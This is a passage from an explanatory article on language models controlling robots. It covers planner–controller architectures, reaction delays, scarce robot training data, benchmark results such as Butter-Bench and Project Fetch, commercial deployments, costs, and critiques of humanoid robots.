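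This allows even a huge model to control a robot smoothly. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, predicts 30 movements at a time for one set of tasks and computes replacements while the robot carries them out. Smooth movement doesn't mean quick reactions, though. The longest delay before a robot responds to something is roughly:

delay = time between looks + time to compute a chunk

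A robot that carries out 50 movements a second can still take up to 0.8 seconds to react to a change if its model receives a new image every half second and takes 0.3 seconds to compute the next chunk of movements. A company that advertises only the rate of movement therefore hasn't disclosed how quickly its robot reacts. For this reason, *ScaleVLA* reports the rate of movement and the time to compute a chunk separately.

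Vision-language-action models can also fail when a room looks different from those in their training data. Ge and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which such models and similar learned controllers typically kept only 12% to 16% of their success rate when objects were in random positions. GPT-6 Astra, using a set of tools, kept 87%. This flexibility makes it attractive to keep a general language model in the system.

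### A slow planner above a fast controller

Two-speed systems combine a large, slower model that interprets the request with a small, faster one that moves the robot. Figure's Helix and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, both announced in early 2025, are well-known examples. In Helix, the large model passes the small one a list of numbers that represents the scene and the goal. Gemini Robotics runs its large model in the cloud and a smaller part on the robot. The π0.6 model, described in *π∗0.6* (2025), uses a single network that writes short sub-tasks as text and produces movements more often than it writes sub-tasks.

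The rates in this table are the developers' own figures:

| System | Large model | Commands to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version | 1 to 3 answers a second | 1 to 3 a second |
| π0.6 | Writes sub-tasks less often than movements | 50 a second |
| Gemini Robotics | About a quarter of a second from image to movements | 50 a second |
| Helix | 7 to 9 answers a second | 200 a second |

The fast part of the system doesn't have to understand language. Many commercial four-legged robots come with a trained walking controller, and Berman and colleagues connected language models to one. The language model set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the controller moved the legs. This is the easiest way to put an existing language model in a body, because the controller already handles balance.

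A planner can also make a good controller worse. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a vision-language-action model controlling a robot arm, the combination did worse overall than the controller alone. Older language models were especially harmful because they interfered with movements that would have worked. The best recent ones closed most of the gap and helped on tasks the controller couldn't do by itself.

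### Clearing a table

Suppose the tea shop buys a robot with a two-speed system. Its planner observes the scene once a second and takes one second to produce an output. Its controller observes the scene every half second, takes 0.3 seconds to compute, and outputs 50 movements that would take one second in total. The owner says, "Clear the table."

1. Speech software turns the request into text. The planner receives it with a camera image that shows two cups and a plate.
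2. The planner writes the first sub-task, "put the nearer cup on the trolley".
3. The controller takes this sentence, the latest images and the current joint angles, and predicts a chunk of target angles and gripper positions.
4. Simple motor controllers compare each joint's target with its actual angle, perhaps a thousand times a second, and set the turning force:

force = *k* × (target angle − actual angle) − *d* × joint speed

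Here *k* sets how strongly the motor corrects an error, and *d* slows the joint down so that it doesn't overshoot. This level of control doesn't represent objects such as a cup or a table.

Halfway to the trolley, the cup slips out of the gripper, 80 cm above the floor:

| Time after the slip | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The motors keep following the old chunk |
| 0.4 seconds | The cup hits the floor |
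| 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | The first movements based on an image of the slip begin |
| 1 to 2 seconds | The planner's first answer that takes the slip into account arrives |

The robot has almost no chance of catching the cup. A simple rule that tightened the gripper whenever its force sensors detected slipping might have kept the cup from falling, but that rule would have to run in a control layer below both models, checking the sensors hundreds of times a second.

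Until the planner answers, the controller's instruction is still to put the cup on the trolley. If the controller's training included recoveries, it might reach down for the cup. Otherwise it may carry on to the trolley and open an empty gripper. This is another case of the stale state problem, because the sub-task is based on the cup still being in the gripper.

The planner is slow, but it has the knowledge to deal with what comes next. If the cup is whole, the planner can write "pick up the cup from the floor". If the cup is broken, it should stop the robot and call a person, since customers could cut themselves and a gripper made for cups is poorly suited to picking up splinters. If the planner uses only its list of completed steps, it may report that the table is clear.

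### Why robot data is scarce

Developers can train language models on the enormous amount of text that people have written for their own purposes, but people don't produce a comparable record of joint angles and gripper forces in daily life. Brohan and colleagues noted that leading models had been trained on billions of words and images from the web, and thought robot data was unlikely to reach that scale in the near future.

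Their own recordings came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* puts the collection at about 130,000 episodes. If each episode lasted 30 seconds, with three movements a second and eight numbers per movement, the collection would contain about 94 million numbers describing movement. An agent that thought continuously and wrote 50 tokens a second would produce more tokens than that in a month.

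Robot data is also harder to share than text, because a list of joint angles for one arm is useless for an arm with different joints. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined recordings from different kinds of robots to address this. *Rho* uses a common format of up to 32 numbers, which can describe one arm or several. A common format makes it possible to train on all the recordings together, but a two-fingered gripper still can't move like a hand.

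### Substitutes for robot data

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot by remote control while software records the camera images and commands. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but an hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. Operators also tend to record clean successes, so the training data may include very few failures, such as dropped cups. Even a model with broad training may need more demonstrations for a new job. *RoboQuest*, for instance, trained π0.5 further on separate demonstrations for each task.

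Training in simulation is much cheaper than training on real robots, because a computer can run many copies of a robot at once and nothing breaks. SayCan's estimates of success came from practice in a simulator, where software made the images look more realistic. By 2026, language models could set up such training themselves. Given four hours and a graphics processor, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best walking and balancing controllers in Berman and colleagues' tests.

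Wang and colleagues saw the same approach in a simulated soccer match between humanoid robots. When agents had a graphics processor, training software and an example of how to use it, they trained a controller in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches. Without these, they wrote the walking code by hand and won none of 20. But both sets of results come from simulators, and a controller that exploits a simulator's simplified physics may make a real robot fall over. Friction, cloth and liquids are particularly hard to simulate.

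Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data. It shows how people clear tables in thousands of kitchens, but not how hard they grip a cup or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. A developer has to estimate the hand's movements from the images and adapt them to a robot's body. Ordinary web images and text are easier to use, and RT-2 and π0.6 were both trained on them along with robot data. Web images and text teach a model what a teapot is, but not how to pour from one.

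Robots can also learn from their own attempts, which include the mistakes that demonstrations leave out. As in other reinforcement learning, a person or a program has to score each attempt. *π∗0.6* presents a version of the π models that learns this way. Scoring can take a lot of labour. For SayCan, three people watched each video, and two had to agree that the robot had succeeded.

Trying again is also much easier in a simulator, which can return to a saved moment, than with a real robot, which needs someone to replace the cup it dropped. On 391 simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues found that unlimited resets raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 28% to 53%. Telling it the exact position of every object helped less, raising the rate to 45%. In two-thirds of the successes with resets, the agent had gone back to a saved moment partway through the task.

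Ge and colleagues did not train on robot data. After a failure, their programming agent improves the tools by rewriting code, while the models' weights stay frozen. With these tools, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 60% of 25 simulated attempts on five tasks, close to the 58.1% scored by the best learned controller on the public leaderboard. The two scores come from different test procedures, and Opus took more than 13 minutes per attempt. Even so, the result is the best support here for the strong reading of the engineering claim, because the developers changed only the software around an existing model. The approach works when the robot can wait for the model's output. A robot that has to balance or catch a falling cup still needs a fast controller, and for legged robots that is usually one trained on movement.

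## What robots run by language models have managed

A language model can set the force in each of a robot's joints, or it can send commands to a controller that already handles walking and balance. Berman and colleagues tested both extremes and several arrangements in between, so their study is a good guide to how much of a robot's work a language model can do.

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies, including several generations of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simplest bodies were standard toy systems from robotics research, such as a pole that the model has to keep upright. The researchers also invented a pinball game, TwinFlipper, because the models had probably seen solutions to the standard systems in their training data. The harder bodies were simulations of two robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree: the Go2, a robot dog with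 12 joints, and the G1, a humanoid with 29. A simulated arm with seven joints did kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove.

The models controlled these bodies in four ways:

| Way of controlling the robot | What the model produces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Joint forces, or hand movements for the arm | Opus 4.6 balanced the dog but couldn't stand it up; the models completed 0% to 5.5% of arm tasks |
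| Writing a program | Python code that reads the sensors and moves the joints | Several models balanced the dog for nearly two seconds |
| Training a controller | A scoring rule, a network and a training schedule | Usually worse than a written program on the toys |
| Supervising a ready-made controller | Walking speeds, or corrections to proposed arm movements | Simple navigation, and far more arm tasks than under direct control |

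No model got the humanoid up from the floor. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best overall score, 0.389, where 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4, from the year before, had the lowest, 0.115.

### Why the models need a controller

Slow answers did not cause the failures on the legged robots, because the simulator paused while the model answered. A model still has to choose 12 or 29 forces that work together, and a small error can tip the robot over. A program can correct a lean many times a second, and the model can rewrite the program after seeing how the robot fell.

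On the pole and the pinball game, first attempts were about equally good across most generations of models, but newer models improved more with each retry. First attempts matter more outside the simulator, because a real humanoid that falls over 20 times may need repairs. Only a few models achieved a robust balance on the first try. Opus 4.6 never managed to stand the dog up when the dog's starting positions included lying on its back.

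The researchers let the simulator run during the arm tests. Newer models were better at reaching the right object, touching it and gripping it, but the best of them completed the task in only 11 of 200 attempts.

When the language models supervised a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode too many good movements. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share. Its readiness to overrule MolmoAct may explain both results. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, so this needs more testing.

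### Losing track of where the robot is

Once a controller handles walking, the main difficulty is navigation. The models attempted eleven tasks with the simulated dog, such as finding a red ball in a walled arena, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40.

The most useful aids were simple. A compass reading in degrees helped every model tested, while a picture overlaid with distances made almost no difference. For the robot arm, a small movable cursor that identified the object beneath it and gave its distance raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. These results suggest that the models had enough images but couldn't work out precise positions from them.

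More reasoning usually didn't help. Opus 4.6's navigation score varied by less than three points across the main reasoning settings, and extra reasoning seemed to interfere with quick reactions. Mythos Preview was the exception, gaining up to 14 points. The models also relied mostly on recent events. When the researchers deleted most of the history during arm tasks, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse.

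In one test without a camera, the model had to plan a whole walk from a map. Mythos Preview did well on an L-shaped hallway after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The models seem to have learned one particular sequence of moves, which wouldn't help much in a tea shop where customers move the chairs.

Tests on a real Go2 produced similar mistakes. The researchers placed the robot dog facing away from a table marked with a blue X, about 25 feet away. Many models stopped the dog too far from the table. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door until someone stopped it. In another run, Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to the left, but the dog walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

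The researchers also asked models to steer the robot dog once around the office corridors using only its camera. Every model failed, whichever harness it used.

### Programming a robot dog

The results are much better when the task is to write software for a robot that can already walk. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks in a day, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long.

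Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog and its sensors, because the internet had several conflicting sets of instructions. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method after reading incorrect claims, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. The Claude team also made mistakes. It once told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. It also trained its detector to look for a green ball, and the detector stopped working when someone put the ball on green artificial grass.

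The experiment had two teams and lasted one day, so it can't give a precise estimate of how much Claude helps. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed them down more than it would slow other people.

In August 2025, the best Claude model couldn't do these tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming parts ten months later with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team:

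| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told Opus 4.7 when to start the next task. The model connected to the camera and the other sensors, wrote a program to control the robot dog, tracked its position and detected the ball.

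Opus 4.7 still failed at the last step, bringing the ball back. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't control the ball well enough to return it. People had managed this with a hand controller after some practice, because they could see the ball going off course and adjust the next push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and extra software around them.

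The speed comparison between the model and people is evidence of progress, but the people were new to robots and the work was largely coding. It is much weaker evidence about jobs that require steady contact with an object, such as wiping a table.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested models on a harder programming job, writing software for a drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and compared the software from 15 models with software its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched or beat the staff's software on four parts in its best runs, but its average result did so on only three.

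The missing part was turning a video of the office into an accurate map. On the real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the comparison software did, but it couldn't fly from one room to another. In one flight it steered the drone into a wall where its map showed a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs argue that models may suddenly become able to do the full job once they can make the map. That's plausible, but the test covered one floor plan at low speed, and other weaknesses may appear in less familiar places.

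### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planner of a household robot separately from its controller. The small wheeled robot had a tray, a camera and ready-made software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. It had no hands, so it needed no vision-language-action model to control its movements. The planner was a language model that ran in a ReAct loop and chose actions such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or messaging a person.

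The job was to fetch butter for someone in an office. Each model attempted the whole job, and each of five parts of it, five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
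| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini and Opus differ by a single success in 30 attempts, so the ranking means little, but the gap between models and people is much too large for chance to explain.

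Some failures were social. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Others were spatial. Opus 4.1 correctly picked out one bag as likely to hold the butter, but after turning for a better view it turned back too far, got lost and gave up. Its score of 60% on the route-planning task was probably luck. The models kept choosing points on the other side of walls, and repeated failures happened to move the robot around the corner.

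The researchers also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further to plan robots' actions. It scored 27%, lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra robot training doesn't necessarily produce a better planner.

The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Ilie and colleagues' comparison shows that Claude quickly improved at programming the robot dog. But the navigation mistakes in the 2026 tests were similar to those in Butter-Bench, so a shop owner shouldn't assume the problem has gone away.

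Sharrock and colleagues also explain why robot companies haven't had to solve it yet. Figure's Helix system used a language model with only 7 billion parameters as its planner. In demonstrations such as folding clothes, the hard part is moving the hands, so a better planner wouldn't add much. Planning will matter more when robots can do enough different things to have a real choice of what to do next.

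### Robots with trained hands

Vision-language-action models can do physical work that no general language model has done through direct control. The best-known evidence comes from a list of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. It included turning a sock inside out, opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Holson expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more, but within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the list. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* puts the total at 11 out of 15, while Understanding AI's *why humanoid robots wont catch up* (2026) puts it at ten.

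The robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts, and on nearly all the tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person. People had first guided it through each task by remote control to produce training examples. The sock task required 176 successful examples, or around eight hours of data. The robot then worked autonomously, but only after a lot of human preparation for each task.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence for the research organisation Epoch AI in February. They sorted tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially, whatever the robot's shape. Their assessment is independent of the robot companies, but much of the underlying evidence comes from company videos and claims:

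| Robot and job | Reported performance | Source of the evidence | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | About 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker | Uncut company video | No prolonged failures in the hour |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into batteries | 99% reliability at human speed | Company claim about its factory | Not stated |
| Amazon's Vulcan arm, picking and storing goods | Nearly human speed | Warehouse deployment | A person handles the few items it can't |
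| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | Over 99%, as roboticists estimate for such warehouse work | Commercial use | An employee moves it to the right place |

Physical Intelligence's models have also folded laundry and tidied rooms in homes that weren't in their training data. Rivière and Denain consider these two the household tasks closest to commercial use. For most others, nobody had shown that a robot could do the task in an unfamiliar home. Assembling furniture was still at an early research stage. In the closest demonstration, the robot held the planks while a person put in the screws.

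It's hard to tell which of these systems is best. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that anyone keeps up to date. Comparing two robots fairly is harder than comparing two chatbots' answers to the same question, because the robots need the same room and the same objects, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt.

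In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI claimed the same from one video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these claims hold up outside the companies' own tests, robots would need much less preparation than the sock required.

### What robots do for paying customers

Robots that mainly move around are the most established. They deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect remote equipment. Amazon has deployed over a million robots, though most have little autonomy. Robots that handle varied objects do best in warehouses, where the owner can design the building around them.

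Humanoids are less advanced. According to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Boston Dynamics' Atlas is still in trials at Hyundai, as is Hexagon's AEON at a BMW site. Xinrui Bi of the robot maker AgiBot said there wasn't yet enough data for robots to run entirely on their own at scale. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces new abilities for Google's robots but says most robots still run fixed programs or are controlled by a remote operator.

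In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot at work in a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. It took boxes off a shelf and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers, at around 40 seconds per box. Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast, and that teaching the robot to pick up a new product took five minutes.

A robot that takes 40 seconds per box moves 90 boxes an hour. If it handled 99% of them correctly, a person would have to step in almost once an hour. At 99.9%, a person would have to step in about once every 11 hours. At 52%, the rate Physical Intelligence's robot achieved on its much harder tasks, it would be 43 times an hour. The report doesn't include Galbot's actual rate or the sizes of the humanoid fleets it describes. The intervention rate would be more useful to an owner than the fleet size, because one employee could look after many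 robots at 99.9% but would have trouble keeping up with one at 52%.

The company 1X planned to put legged humanoids into some homes by the end of 2026, but said families with young children couldn't take part. Understanding AI expects the first household deployments to be very limited, with some depending heavily on remote operators. A remote operator can make a household robot useful, but the customer is then partly paying for a person's labour and letting that person look around the house.

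Cost is another barrier. In autumn 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of what today's robots could do across about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* notes that Claude made some of the ratings. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots could do 74% of physical work in the United States, but about two-thirds of that was in places built for them. They were competitive on cost for only 0.3% of tasks.

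Packing by hand was one of the few jobs where a robot was cheaper, at $45,400 a year compared with $49,000 for a worker. For welding, cleaning and washing dishes, robots cost 3.8 to nearly six times as much as people. Equipment has historically become about 3% cheaper each year. If the full cost of a robot fell at that rate and wages stayed the same, a robot that now costs four times as much as a worker would take about 45 years to cost the same. Faster robots or cheaper manufacturing could shorten this a lot, so the estimate is more a reason to watch costs than a forecast.

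### Brooks's case against humanoids

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, is the best-known critic of the idea that general-purpose humanoids will arrive soon. He argues that hands need a sense of touch to be dexterous, that large walking robots are dangerous near people, and that demonstrations often hide how much humans are helping. He also thinks people underestimate how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product, and wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology make it into a deployed robot less than ten years after a lab demonstration. If we count from RT-2 in 2023, vision-language-action models would reach deployed robots in about 2033, though the laundry-folding robots might be an exception.

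The builders' best reply is that a robot can judge force without force sensors. Holson, too, had thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require such sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robot has none. Its wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model learns to estimate the force from those images. Holson told Scientific American that this worked "way better than I expected".

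So cameras can replace touch in at least some tasks that seemed to need it. But with a success rate of 52%, Brooks may still be right that reliable work requires touch. That figure doesn't show how many of the failures came from the lack of touch. Researchers could test this by training the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without touch sensors, then comparing the results on objects it had never handled. The key demonstration is also less general than it looks. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so its developers had probably trained it on those particular locks.

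Holson released a harder list in January 2026, with tasks such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said that people, including himself, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. A backflip is hard for a person, but a robot doing one lands on a floor that doesn't move, whereas a robot picking up a can has to deal with an object that moves, bends or slips.

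The argument about safety is stronger, and many builders design around it. A humanoid that loses power falls over. Suppose it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor. The energy of the fall is roughly:

energy = mass × gravity × height = 60 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules

That's about the energy of a 5 kg box of tea falling 11 metres. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers, but plans to let them work near people by having them slow down or stop when someone approaches. 1X makes its robot light and flexible. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms, which doesn't fall over when the power goes off but can't climb stairs.

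Besides power failures, robots have other hardware problems that a better language model wouldn't fix. Agility found that some robots fell because their legs failed when they crouched. A circuit board bent a little with every step and, after thousands of steps, started to disconnect a cable. Unitree's G1 can overheat. In July 2026, the analyst Reyk Knuhtsen said that its operators could get five to 15 minutes of work from it before ten minutes of rest.

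Brooks's point about hidden human help fits some robot demonstrations well but not others, so viewers need to know which kind a video shows. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in October 2024, almost certainly under remote control. Dancing robots often run on their own, but they handle hardly any objects. In Physical Intelligence's household tasks, people controlled the robot during training but not during the test.

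The builders disagree about how close they are. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, told Understanding AI that working in front of a new background was basically solved, at least at his company. He was less sure about robots handling unfamiliar objects, such as a backpack with buckles when the robot had learned on zips. Theophile Gervet of Genesis AI wants robot companies to concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and expects general-purpose AI companies to provide the long-term planning. Dividing the work this way may be harder than it sounds, because people often change a plan because of something they learn while carrying it out.

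Holson has shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. The data supports his change of mind about dexterity, but it also supports Brooks's view that a general-purpose humanoid is years away, even if Brooks is wrong about cameras.

### A robot with a job that never ends

A persistent agent in a body would need a lasting goal, memory over weeks and the ability to do physical work unattended. A robot vacuum already combines these in a narrow sense, though it is inflexible, like a thermostat. It can keep the same floor clean for years using a saved map and a schedule, with a person only emptying the dust and occasionally freeing it from a cable.

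None of the robots that handle varied objects has shown the same persistence. Physical Intelligence's most recent model, as of late summer 2026, could remember up to 15 minutes of its own actions by turning past observations into text. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, so the robot can't keep all of it in a context window. Figure's hour of sorting packages is long for a demonstration in this field, but it covered only one job. Vulcan and Stretch work for much longer, but their tasks hardly change and people are around to help.

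The language models in the robot tests didn't have lasting goals either. In Butter-Bench, the researchers cleared the context between tasks and allowed 15 minutes for the longest one. Opus 4.7 worked on the robot dog for 12 minutes, and a researcher approved its commands.

Developers could still connect parts that already work. Andon Labs built the Butter-Bench harness by extending the one from Vending-Bench, whose agents run a simulated business for months. The harness can keep the goal and the notes, and call the robot like any other tool. The tea shop's agent could notice that a shelf was running low, send a wheeled robot to the storeroom and record the trip for next week. But that robot has no hands, so a person would have to put the tins on its tray.
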